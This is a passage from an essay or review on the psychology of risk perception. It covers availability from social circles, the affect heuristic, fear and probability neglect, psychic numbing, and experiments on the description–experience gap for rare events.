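That is a serious problem for a textbook finding, but it doesn't settle whether the bias exists. Pachur also found eight datasets with estimates but no measure of coverage. With all eleven included, the evidence still leaned against a bias but was inconclusive. When he used people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was, instead of sorting the causes into two groups, he found a small effect in the expected direction. Ranks also leave out the size of people's estimates. If people multiplied their estimate for tornadoes by five without moving it past another cause, the ranking would stay the same.

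Pachur sorted the causes of death partly by the 1978 paper's statements about which dramatic causes its participants had overestimated, which should have made the bias easier to find in the 1978 data than elsewhere. Dramatic coverage probably has at most a small effect on how people rank causes of death. Pachur adds that the media may still affect how worried people are, or how risky they say something is.

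### Deaths among friends and relatives

People may base their estimates on their own social circle rather than on the news. Hertwig and colleagues tested this by asking 110 German students which of two causes of death killed more people, or which of two diseases had more new cases each year. They compared the students' choices with those that several possible mental processes would produce.

One prediction came from the number of cases that people could recall among family, friends and acquaintances. Another came from how often each cause appeared in German newspapers, which stood in for how easily it came to mind. A third assumed that people knew the true frequencies, regressed by a tenth towards the average. In a second study, 80 more students compared every possible pair of 24 cancers or 24 infections. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and actual shares of students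 choosing each answer:

| Comparisons | Recall from social circle | Newspaper mentions | Regressed true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed causes of death | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Cancers, first study | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Infections, first study | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Cancers, second study | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Infections, second study | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

Newspaper mentions predicted choices between cancers slightly better than recall did, but predicted choices between infections very poorly. Recall did at least reasonably well throughout. In the second study, the researchers also tested another measure of ease, how quickly each student recognised a disease's name, and compared the predictions with individual choices. Recall predicted 78% of the choices between cancers, against 70% for recognition speed and 63% for regressed frequency. For infections, recall and regressed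 frequency each predicted about 62%, and recognition speed 57%. The number of cases people remember therefore seems to predict their judgments of risk better than ease does, at least on these measures of ease.

The figures for recall cover only the pairs for which recall made a prediction, about 24% of the total. For the rest, students usually knew nobody with either disease. Yet they got about 62% of all the comparisons right, so they must have been using something besides recall.

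Recall and regressed frequency are also hard to tell apart, because people tend to know more victims of common diseases than of rare ones. In his reanalysis, Pachur therefore held the true ranking constant. He found very strong evidence, with odds of about 120 to 1, that recall from the social circle still predicted people's estimates. For media coverage, the odds were about 6 to 1 against any link.

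*How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) tested availability against the affect heuristic, in which people judge a risk by the good or bad feeling it gives them. Students estimated how often various causes killed people, rated how risky the causes were, and put a monetary value on preventing a death. Recall of cases from their social circles fitted their answers best overall, but the paper also reports evidence that people combine recall and feeling, either by using one after the other or by blending them.

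People can judge the frequency of ordinary causes of death fairly well from their social circles. In Pachur's data, the deaths people recalled from their circles tracked the national figures more closely than media coverage did. This method works much less well for a hazard that kills everyone in a city once a century, because before the disaster nobody knows a victim.

### Imagining what has never happened

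People can't recall instances of an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people instead make up scenarios, or stories that lead from the present to the event. The event will seem likely if a convincing scenario comes to mind, and almost impossible if none does. They offered this as a suggestion and ran no experiments on it in that paper.

Later experiments support the first half. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate they had imagined winning a better chance. Hertwig and Wulff describe another experiment, in which imagining events such as committing an armed robbery and being caught raised people's estimates of how likely those events were. In some cases, imagining an event also changed people's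 behaviour. However, the participants in these studies imagined familiar kinds of events, and none had to invent an unprecedented one.

If the effect carries over, films, novels and public warnings could make an unprecedented catastrophe seem more likely without adding any evidence. Tversky and Kahneman thought many readers would have noticed this after seeing a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war. Slovic and colleagues give the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. Leading researchers raised the remote possibility that new organisms could escape and cause contamination, and soon regretted it as the public discussion moved to ever scarier scenarios. An anecdote like this can't show that the public's estimates ended up too high.

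Memory can also make people complacent. In a 1962 study, the geographer Robert Kates found that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining a flood worse than any they had seen. The floods they had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. For the same reason, people who judge the chance of nuclear war by remembering earlier ones, or the chance of an AI catastrophe by thinking of victims they know, will probably arrive at a very low figure.

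The smallpox question in the 1978 study gives some reason to doubt that people always take "no instances" to mean "no risk". The two groups' average estimates were 88 and 37 deaths a year, when the true figure was zero. However, asking people for a number encourages them to give one, and any error had to be an overestimate because the true figure was zero. The students also knew that smallpox had once killed people, which they could not know about a catastrophe without precedent.

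People can overestimate the causes they are shown and underestimate the missing ones in the same judgment. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, and asked what share of failures each reason caused. Students who saw the full diagram assigned 8% of failures to "all other problems". Students whose diagram left out the starter, the ignition and vandalism should have assigned about 47% to that category, but they assigned only about twice as much as the first group. In a second study, people who saw an incomplete diagram also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. Professional mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were.

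A film about a computer fault that starts a nuclear war could lead people to overestimate the chance of war starting that way and neglect all the other ways it could start. Surveys that ask people to name possible causes of human extinction can show which causes come to mind, but not whether people's estimates of the total probability are too high or too low. That depends on how much they exaggerate the causes they think of and how many they miss.

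## Experiments on feelings and perceived risk

People may also judge a hazard by how they feel about it, without recalling victims or working out odds. To test this, psychologists have changed people's feelings, or pushed people to rely on them, and then measured the effect on their judgments.

Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" in *The affect heuristic* to mean a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. The word "treasure", for example, tends to produce such a feeling at once. People who use the affect heuristic judge how risky or beneficial something is by consulting their overall feeling about it, which is quicker than weighing the pros and cons.

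The idea was meant to explain why people think something is less risky the more beneficial they think it is. They tend to see vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as the reverse. Yet across actual hazards, risk and benefit should tend to rise together, because society tolerates dangerous activities mainly when they bring large benefits. A technology that was both very dangerous and nearly useless ought to disappear, though cigarettes are an exception. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people's judgments of risk and benefit were related to how much they liked the thing they were judging.

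The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit could also arise even if feelings had no influence. Someone rating the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits first and report what is left.

### Rating hazards in five seconds

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) put people under time pressure to test whether the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit comes from feelings rather than from subtracting benefits from risks. Subtraction takes time and effort, while consulting a feeling takes very little. If feelings are responsible, the relationship should get stronger when people have less time to think.

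The researchers had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 hazards on seven-point scales. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran down in 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 took as long as they liked. For each hazard, the researchers then checked whether the students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. These are some of the correlations:

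| Hazard | Time pressure | No time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Cars | −0.48 | −0.36 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Nuclear power plants | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Bicycles | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| Average of all 23 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Time pressure made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 hazards. Other ways of analysing the same ratings gave smaller differences. When the researchers averaged the students' ratings for each hazard and compared hazards, the correlation went only from −0.75 to −0.80. When they calculated a correlation across hazards for each student, the average correlation went from −0.33 to −0.45, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

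The time pressure was also mild. The hurried students spent about 4.4 seconds on each rating and the others about 5.5, and people are unlikely to do much careful analysis in one extra second. The result fits the affect heuristic but is weak support for it, because each group had fewer than 30 people.

### Describing only the risk or only the benefit

In their second experiment, Finucane and colleagues tested whether information about a technology's risk changed people's opinion of its benefit, and vice versa. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated its risks and benefits again. Depending on the group, the texts all argued that the risk was high, that it was low, that the benefit was high or that it was low.

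For example, the low-risk text on nuclear power mentioned federal regulators at every plant and stated that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. It did not mention any benefits of nuclear power. After students read it, their average rating of the risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, but their average rating of the benefit also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02.

In 10 of the 12 combinations of text and technology, the judgment that the text didn't mention moved in the predicted direction. The effect was less consistent among individual students. The texts changed the judgment they were aimed at, in the intended direction, only half the time. In those cases, the other judgment moved as predicted 45% of the time, didn't change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

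Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, having registered their plans in advance. These were the average changes in the judgment that the text left out:

| Claim in the text | Other judgment | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
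| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up. The fourth failed because people who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their opinion of its benefits but did not think it more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a small benefit may not stir much feeling, or that people realise useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. The failure also weakens an idea from the questionnaire studies, that people would rate nuclear war as riskier because it has no benefits.

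The replication makes it fairly certain that information about risk affects judgments of benefit. It is less certain that the effect works through feelings, because neither team measured how people felt about the technologies after reading. A reader might take a one-sided text as a hint that experts approve of nuclear power, and infer that it must be useful as well as safe. As Efendic and colleagues acknowledge, explanations that don't involve feelings remain plausible.

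A better test would change people's feelings without telling them anything about the hazard. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment of this kind by Johnson and Tversky. People who had read a sad newspaper article then gave higher risk estimates for various causes of death, such as floods and disease, than people who had read a happy one. Feelings can therefore raise perceived risk even when the hazard didn't cause them. The evidence on how mood affects the inverse relationship is contradictory. In an earlier study a bad mood strengthened it, but the American participants in the replication showed it slightly more strongly when they felt cheerful.

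### When fear and judgment disagree

According to the affect heuristic, people use their feelings to judge how risky something is. Loewenstein and colleagues went further with their risk-as-feelings hypothesis. They proposed that people assess a risk and react to it emotionally at the same time, and that when the two conflict, the emotion often decides what people do. For example, many people with phobias are afraid even though they know there is little to fear.

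The emotions here are those people feel while deciding, such as dread or worry. Economists had already allowed for emotions people expect to feel later, such as regret over a bad bet, which fit easily into a calculation of costs and benefits. Fear felt while deciding is harder to include because it depends on things that should not affect the calculation.

Vividness can affect how much people will pay for insurance. In one study, people offered more for flight insurance that covered death from "terrorist acts" than for insurance that covered death from "all possible causes", which includes terrorism. Flood insurance, by contrast, is hard to sell even with large subsidies, perhaps because few people have a frightening picture of a flood in mind. People who have been through a flood or earthquake, or know someone who has, are much more likely to buy insurance. This holds even among people who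 think a future disaster equally likely, so experience seems to affect the decision in some way besides raising their estimate of the likelihood.

Nearness in time also affects feelings. In a 1971 experiment, Shlomo Breznitz told people that they would receive the same strong electric shock in 3, 6 or 12 minutes. Those who had 12 minutes to wait had a lower average heart rate than the other two groups. Ned Welch, a co-author of *Risk as Feelings*, offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 refused. When the day came, six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 changed their minds.

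Some of the six may have failed to think of a joke. But Welch also ran a version in which half of the students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before deciding. Only 6% of those who watched it agreed to tell a joke, compared with 33% of the others. The film contained no information about the joke or the audience, so fear is the most likely reason for the difference, although each group had only about 30 students.

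If fear rises as a danger approaches, a catastrophe that may be decades away will frighten people less than its probability and severity would justify. Elke Weber later made this argument about climate change, though going from minutes to decades is a large extrapolation. Loewenstein and colleagues also suspected that people are slow to fear dangers that evolution did not prepare them for, such as guns and cars. Most of their evidence concerned how quickly people and monkeys learn to fear snakes, so it does not show how people learn to fear a new technology.

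Probability seems to have little effect on fear. In several experiments, researchers told people the probability that they would receive a painful shock, then measured their heart rate or how much they sweated while they waited. Larger shocks made people more anxious, but higher probabilities did not, except that people relaxed when the probability was zero.

Weber and Christopher Hsee found a similar split when they asked people about risky investments. The prices people would pay depended on both the probabilities and the amounts at stake, but their ratings of how worried they would be while waiting for the outcome did not clearly depend on the probabilities. Loewenstein and colleagues attribute this to people reacting to a mental image of the outcome, which is the same whatever the odds. Someone imagining a lottery win pictures much the same thing whether the odds are 1 in 10,000 or 1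 in 10 million.

### The price of avoiding an electric shock

If fear ignores probability and also drives choices, then choices about frightening outcomes should depend less on probability than choices about dull ones. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested this prediction. In one of their studies, people stated the most they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a brief but painful electric shock. Loewenstein and colleagues report these amounts:

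| Outcome | Paid to avoid a 1% chance | Paid to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are close to what prospect theory would predict. Tversky and Kahneman's weights for losses are about 4% for a 1% chance and 94% for a 99% chance, which would give prices of about $0.80 and $19. People would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of the shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance. If they had valued the shock in the same way as the money, the second price would have been about 40 cents.

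Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weight people give a probability depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses, which prospect theory doesn't allow for. They found something similar with pleasant outcomes, where people preferred the prize that aroused less emotion when both prizes were certain, but the one that aroused more when the chance of winning was small.

The result about prizes did not replicate. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated the choice between prizes in *Many Labs 2*, a large project that tested well-known findings in many different samples. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The difference between the certain and uncertain prizes was statistically reliable, but it was tiny (d = −0.08; psychologists usually call 0.2 small) and in the opposite direction from the original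 result.

Klein and colleagues did not test how much people would pay to avoid shocks, which is more relevant to catastrophe. Other researchers' results on unpleasant outcomes conflict. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), participants chose between lotteries in which the losing outcomes were real electric shocks. The researchers used these choices to estimate the curvature of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function and got values similar to those from earlier studies of money. Participants overweighted small chances of a shock, but no more than people overweight small chances of losing money.

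*Money does not stink* reports the opposite for bad smells. To make the losses equal in value, the researchers first measured how much each person would pay to avoid smelling an unpleasant odour. They then offered gambles in which the person could lose that amount of money or have to smell the odour. Participants actually smelled the odours and lost the money. They were less sensitive to probability when gambling with odours than with money.

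Even where the effect appears, emotion may not be the cause. *Valuing Money and Things* points out that people can multiply $20 by 1%, at least roughly, but can't multiply a shock by 1%. They may therefore pay less attention to the probability of any outcome that isn't a number, whether or not it frightens them. This would explain why the prices looked strange when people had to turn a shock and a percentage into dollars, and why the oddity disappeared when they only had to choose between lotteries. It would also explain the odour results. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test outcomes that are frightening and numerical, or dull and non-numerical.

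### Probability neglect

In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when a danger arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He called this "probability neglect". Governments then come under pressure to act against unlikely dangers, sometimes at great expense.

The claim is too strong if taken literally. People offered more to avoid a 99% chance of a shock than a 1% chance, and in the experiment with real shocks they took probability into account about as much as they do with money. People also care about differences between very small probabilities. In one study of insect sprays, they were willing to pay considerably more to cut the risk of poisoning from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, although the second change prevents twice as many poisonings.

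A weaker version of probability neglect fits the evidence better. People distinguish sharply between a danger that could happen and one that can't, but their worry changes little with the odds in between. Their choices follow the odds more closely, especially when they can compare options side by side. A survey that asks how worried people are about a catastrophe is therefore likely to show more of this neglect than an experiment that asks them to choose between two policies.

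Even the weaker version doesn't imply that people will fear every remote catastrophe, because someone with no image of an event may feel nothing about it. Once that person has an image, their fear may jump from none to a great deal, even though the odds haven't changed. We can't tell from the experiments where this switch happens for catastrophes, because most of the probabilities they used were far higher than one in a million.

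### The number of victims

Feelings may also fail to grow with the number of people a disaster would kill, which Slovic calls psychic numbing. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Participants were willing to spend about $1,100 per life in the smaller case and $100 in the larger one.

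This big difference is partly defensible. A disease that threatens more people gives researchers more lives to save, so a sensible funder might expect a grant to achieve more. We also can't tell from the answers whether feelings contributed to the difference.

In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) argued that people who calculate what something is worth give steady weight to how much of it there is, while people who go by feeling are relatively insensitive to the amount. In one experiment, people said how much they would donate to save one panda or four. They offered more for four than for one when the pandas were shown as dots, but about the same for either number when they were shown in photographs.

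Feldman and Tam (2021) registered an attempt to repeat this work in *Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) replication & extension*, but the registration shows only that they planned to test it. Because Hsee and Rottenstreich's experiment with prizes failed to replicate, the panda result should probably count for less than the effect of risk information on judgments of benefit, which held up in a much larger test.

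The dread factor is compatible with psychic numbing, even though hazards that kill many people at once score higher on it. People can dread a plane crash more than a car crash without feeling a hundred times worse about 10 million deaths than about 100,000. The questionnaires asked only whether a hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, so they did not distinguish 100,000 deaths from 10 million.

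Strong feeling can thus make people insensitive both to low probability, which leads them to worry too much, and to large scale, which leads them to worry too little. Suppose someone is equally alarmed by a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths. The expected toll is 10 deaths in the first case and a million in the second, so that person is too alarmed by the first danger, not alarmed enough by the second, or both.

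## Choice experiments on described and experienced rare events

In the experiments on electric shocks and bad smells, the researchers told people the odds. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have measured the description–experience gap by describing gambles to some people and letting others learn the payoffs by trying the gambles.

### Three kinds of experiment

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) describes three designs, each with two buttons on a computer screen. Each click draws one outcome at random from a hidden gamble.

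- In the sampling design, people click for free as often as they like. They then choose one button for a single draw that counts.
- In the partial-feedback design, every click counts towards people's earnings, but they see only what the button they clicked has paid.
- In the full-feedback design, every click counts, and people also see what the other button would have paid.

With partial feedback, someone who suffers a large loss early may avoid the button that produced it and never learn that the loss was rare. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. The effect may explain why people with partial feedback choose the safe option more often than people with full feedback.

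Greg Barron and Ido Erev used partial feedback in one of the founding studies, published in 2003. One of their problems offered a sure 3 or an 80% chance of 4, which is worth 3.2 on average. Over repeated choices, 63% of participants chose the gamble, compared with 20% in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which described the odds. The rare event here is winning nothing, so giving it too much weight favors the sure 3 and giving it too little favors the gamble.

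However, another difference between the two studies is that Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose once, while Barron and Erev's chose many times, and one bad result matters less to someone who will play again.

### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues used the sampling design in 2004 so that everyone would make only one choice that counted in each problem. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half read descriptions of the gambles and half sampled them. Each student worked on three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people. In each row, option A has the higher expected value:

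| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Sure gain of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Sure loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

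The problem most like a catastrophe is the choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. It resembles a decision about insurance, with a premium slightly below the expected loss of 3.2. Among the students who had read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with 28% of those who had sampled outcomes.

All six differences were in the direction Hertwig and colleagues had predicted, and five were statistically reliable. The average difference was 36 percentage points, much larger than the roughly 10 points that chance alone would produce with groups of 25. The samplers' choices also closely matched those in Barron and Erev's repeated-choice experiment (a correlation of 0.93 across the problems), so repeated choosing is unlikely to have caused the earlier result.

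Elke Weber, Sharoni Shafir and Ann-Renée Blais published a third founding study in 2004, also using the sampling design. Hertwig (2011), in *The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience*, puts the gap in their data at 23 points. Weber and her colleagues also searched the literature for choices between a sure amount and a two-outcome gamble of equal expected value. They found 226, and the researchers had described the odds in all of them. Prospect theory's claim that people overweight rare events therefore rested on studies that told people the odds, which is an unusual way to learn about risk.

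Other animals have to rely on experience. In 1991 the biologist Leslie Real reported that bumblebees, which visit only a few flowers before settling on a type, behave as if rare rewards were rarer than they are.

### What people miss in small samples

The students in the 2004 experiment drew a median of only 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. In the problem with a 10% chance of winning 32, 18 of the 25 samplers never saw the 32. The median number of draws from that gamble was seven, and if all 25 had drawn exactly seven times, about 12 would have been expected to miss it.

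The same arithmetic that shows how seldom doctors see a seizure after a vaccination gives the chance of missing an event in a sample:

| Chance of the event on each draw | Unseen after 7 draws | After 20 draws | After 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 12% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2.5% | 84% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

A sample can also include an event but show it less often than its probability implies. Someone who draws 100 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of loss will see one loss on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none, a 37% chance of seeing exactly one and a 26% chance of seeing more. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance. About 285 of them will see the event twice, the expected number, while 392 will see it less often and 323 more often.

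So more people usually see a rare event too seldom than too often, but not always. With seven draws, for example, 52% of people will see a 10% event at least once, and one sighting in seven draws is a frequency of 14%. Averaged over everyone, the sampled frequencies equal the true probability. But a person who has seen a rare loss three times still makes only one choice, which can't offset the choices of several people who never saw it.

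In the 2004 data, 78% of the samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied, and their choices depended heavily on what they had seen. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 samplers saw the loss less often than expected, and all 12 took the gamble. The other 13 saw it at least as often as expected, and seven of them (54%) chose the sure loss, not far below the 64% of readers who did. Seeing the loss less often than expected seems to explain most of the difference between samplers and readers in this problem. It may not explain all of it, because many of the 13 had probably seen the loss more than one time in ten and should have been more cautious than the readers.

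### The size of the gap across studies

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people from experiments that used the sampling design. On average, people chose as if they underweighted the rare event 9.7 percentage points more often after sampling than after reading a description. The gap was 13.4 points on a second measure, based on how well prospect theory predicted the choices.

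The size of the gap depended heavily on the type of problem. It was 20.2 points when one option was safe and about 7.5 points when both were risky. With two risky options, it nearly disappeared on one of the two measures. The gap grew as the rare event became rarer, but only when one option was safe.

The type of problem may matter partly because of how researchers measure the gap. If both options contain a rare event, sampling can make people underestimate both, and the effects may cancel out. Overweighting and underweighting would also have led to the same choice in 40% of the choices between two risky options, compared with only 13% of those with a safe option, so no gap could have appeared in these cases. Two studies supplied 56% of the choices between two risky options. The smaller gap found for such choices is therefore less certain than the larger one.

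The 2004 students were typical in how little they explored. The median was 20 draws, and in 36% of cases people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. One reason may be that small samples exaggerate the difference between the options, which makes the choice look easier than it is and leaves people little reason to keep drawing. Wulff and colleagues found that the average payoffs people had seen from their two options typically differed by about 40%, compared with 19% for the described gambles.

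People drew more samples when losses were possible and when they were afraid. In two experiments by Renato Frey and colleagues, fearful participants drew a median of 45 samples in both experiments, while happy participants drew a median of 28 in one and six in the other. Fear might therefore narrow the description–experience gap by making people search until they find the rare loss, if they can keep searching.

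### How much sampling error explains

In 2006 Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued that the original result needed no new theory. They reanalysed the 2004 data using the frequencies people had actually seen instead of the true probabilities, and found that prospect theory's usual weighting function explained the samplers' choices well enough (Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer, 2022, *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*). If Fox and Hadar were right, samplers and readers chose differently because they had different information, not because they treated it differently.

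Researchers have tested this by reducing the mismatch between what samplers see and what readers are told. Some have made people draw more samples or controlled which outcomes they see. Others have "yoked" the two groups, by giving each reader the frequencies that a particular sampler saw. These are some of the results that Hertwig collected, in percentage points:

| Change to the experiment | Gap before the change | Gap after it |
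|---|---|---|
| Making stakes ten times higher, which raised the median from 11 draws to 33 | 27 | 13 |
| Requiring 100 draws | 27 | 17 |
| Telling readers the frequencies that samplers saw | 27 | 7 |
| Making the samples match the true odds | 31 | 15 |

The gap fell by between a third and three quarters. The figures for the remaining gaps are too high because they ignore the direction of each difference, so chance alone would keep them above zero. In the yoked experiment with the 7-point gap, the differences were in the predicted direction in only nine of 12 problems when readers saw percentages and seven of 12 when they saw frequencies.

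Wulff and colleagues instead picked out 3,681 cases in which people had happened to see outcomes at close to their true rates. A gap remained. It appeared in five of the six problems that had enough data to examine separately, although those six supplied only 690 of the cases. The researchers concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap but not the only one.

Some of the main opponents in this dispute had already reached a similar position together. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), whose 13 co-authors include Fox, Hertwig and Erev, accepts that a robust gap remains even without sampling error. It uses the term "Black Swan effect" for the extreme case in which people neglect a rare event completely.

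Cubitt and colleagues carried out the most careful attempt to separate the causes. They had 198 people evaluate gambles represented by decks of coloured cards. One group read the percentage of each colour. The others saw cards one at a time, under four sets of conditions:

- One group saw all 40 cards in the deck, knew that this was the whole deck and had a record of the cards on screen when they chose.
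- Another saw the whole deck but had no record, so they had to rely on memory.
- Another had the record, but the researchers did not tell them that they had seen the whole deck.
- The last group saw only 18 cards, which could not match the true proportions exactly.

Overall, people who saw cards chose as if they overweighted the rare event 9.35 percentage points less often than people who read percentages, a difference very close to the average in the meta-analysis. The differences for the three groups that saw the whole deck were in the usual direction but too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who saw 18 cards, the gap was widest where the rare colour had appeared too few times. Seeing the rare colour too few times was also the only individually tested cause that had a statistically reliable effect.

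When they estimated decision weights, Cubitt and colleagues also found that people who relied on memory gave some small chances of winning less weight than readers did. Imperfect memory may therefore contribute a little to the gap. But all the gambles offered gains of up to £16, so the experiment can't show whether people treat rare losses the same way.

### Overweighting after experience

Some researchers have found that people overweight rare events even after sampling. In Cubitt and colleagues' data, every group that had seen the whole deck did so. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner and colleagues reported a reversed gap, with more overweighting after experience than after description.

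Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare decision weights with true probabilities or with the frequencies people saw. Suppose a loss has a true probability of 10%, and someone who has seen it once in 20 draws chooses as if its probability were 7%. That person underweights the loss relative to its true probability but overweights it relative to its 5% frequency in the sample. Hertwig and colleagues made the first comparison in 2004, while most later studies of decision weights have made the second, so both can be right about the same people. The comparison with the true probability matters more for predicting whether people will take enough precautions.

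Even studies that compare weights with sampled frequencies conflict. Wulff and colleagues counted 12 analyses that found underweighting after experience and 14 that found overweighting, while a few others were intermediate or inconclusive. Two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data, using different formulas for the weighting function.

The type of problem again seems to explain part of the conflict. In Wulff and colleagues' analysis, people who sampled a safe and a risky option weighted outcomes roughly in proportion to the frequencies they had seen. Those who sampled two risky options overweighted small frequencies, much as people do when they read a description of the odds. The researchers advise treating these estimates with caution.

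Glöckner and colleagues' result may also have a simple explanation that involves no unusual weighting of rare events. Someone who samples both buttons and finds two outcomes behind one may suspect that the other also has a second outcome, even if it pays the same amount every time. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that what looks like underweighting of a real event could then be overweighting of an imaginary one. For instance, someone might choose the risky button because they suspect that the apparently safe one can also produce a large loss.

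People may simply average the payoffs they have seen from each button and choose the higher average, without weighting probabilities at all. Someone who has seen ten zeros from one button and ten losses of 3 from the other would choose the first. This rule predicted about 66% of choices when people had seen every possible outcome and 89% when they had not. People who read descriptions of the options chose the one with the higher expected value about 55% of the time. Experience therefore seems to make people quite good at choosing between the samples they have seen, but this gives them little protection against a loss they have not seen.

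### Recency and memory

Recency, or giving more weight to the latest outcomes, could make people underweight rare events even in large samples, because a rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. In the 2004 experiment, the average payoffs in the second half of each student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

Later studies disagreed about recency, and Wulff and colleagues found a likely reason. The latest draws predicted choices better than earlier ones when people decided for themselves when to stop, but not when the experimenter set the number of draws. If fading memory caused recency, the effect should have been at least as strong when the experimenter set the number, because people usually drew more then. People who choose when to stop may instead do so soon after seeing an outcome that settles their choice. Their last few draws would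 then match their choice even if they gave those draws no extra weight.

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, a 2025 comparison of people and language models, describes a "wavy recency effect" in experiments where every click earns or loses money. After a rare event, people choose as if it had become less likely, and this effect is strongest about three trials later. Their sensitivity to the event then rises, peaks 12 to 15 trials after it, and falls again. This suggests that people who have just lived through a disaster might relax briefly before becoming more cautious, but each trial takes only seconds, and the experiments don't show how to convert trials into years.

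Fox and Hadar's explanation is harder to defend when people get full feedback. Hertwig and Erev report that rare events still had too little influence after a hundred trials in which people saw what both buttons paid. Small samples can explain this only if people use a small part of what they have seen. In a competition to predict choices from experience, the leading models were all based on the assumption that people recall about five past outcomes for each option and choose the option that did better in those. Someone who recalls five outcomes at random from a hundred would have a 59% chance of missing an event that had occurred ten times.

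### Unknown odds and statistical confidence

Samplers can never be certain of the odds, and many people dislike betting on unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. This could make them avoid sampled gambles, but the samplers who faced a possible loss of 32 in the 2004 experiment took the gamble much more often than the readers did, so ambiguity aversion alone can't explain that result. Cubitt and colleagues also didn't find a reliable difference between people who knew they had seen the whole deck and people who did not.

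Klingebiel and Zhu looked at a related difference in how confident people can be, given the information they have. Their method can be applied to the choice between the sure loss of 3 and the chance of losing 32. The sure loss is better on average if the chance of losing 32 is above 9.4% (3 divided by 32), so someone who has read that the chance is 10% knows that the sure loss is better. If someone instead began by treating every probability as equally likely and then saw the larger loss once in ten draws, there is still about a 28% chance that the gamble is better. After ten draws without a loss, that figure is about 66%, and taking the gamble would be sensible given the evidence, even if it proved to be a mistake.

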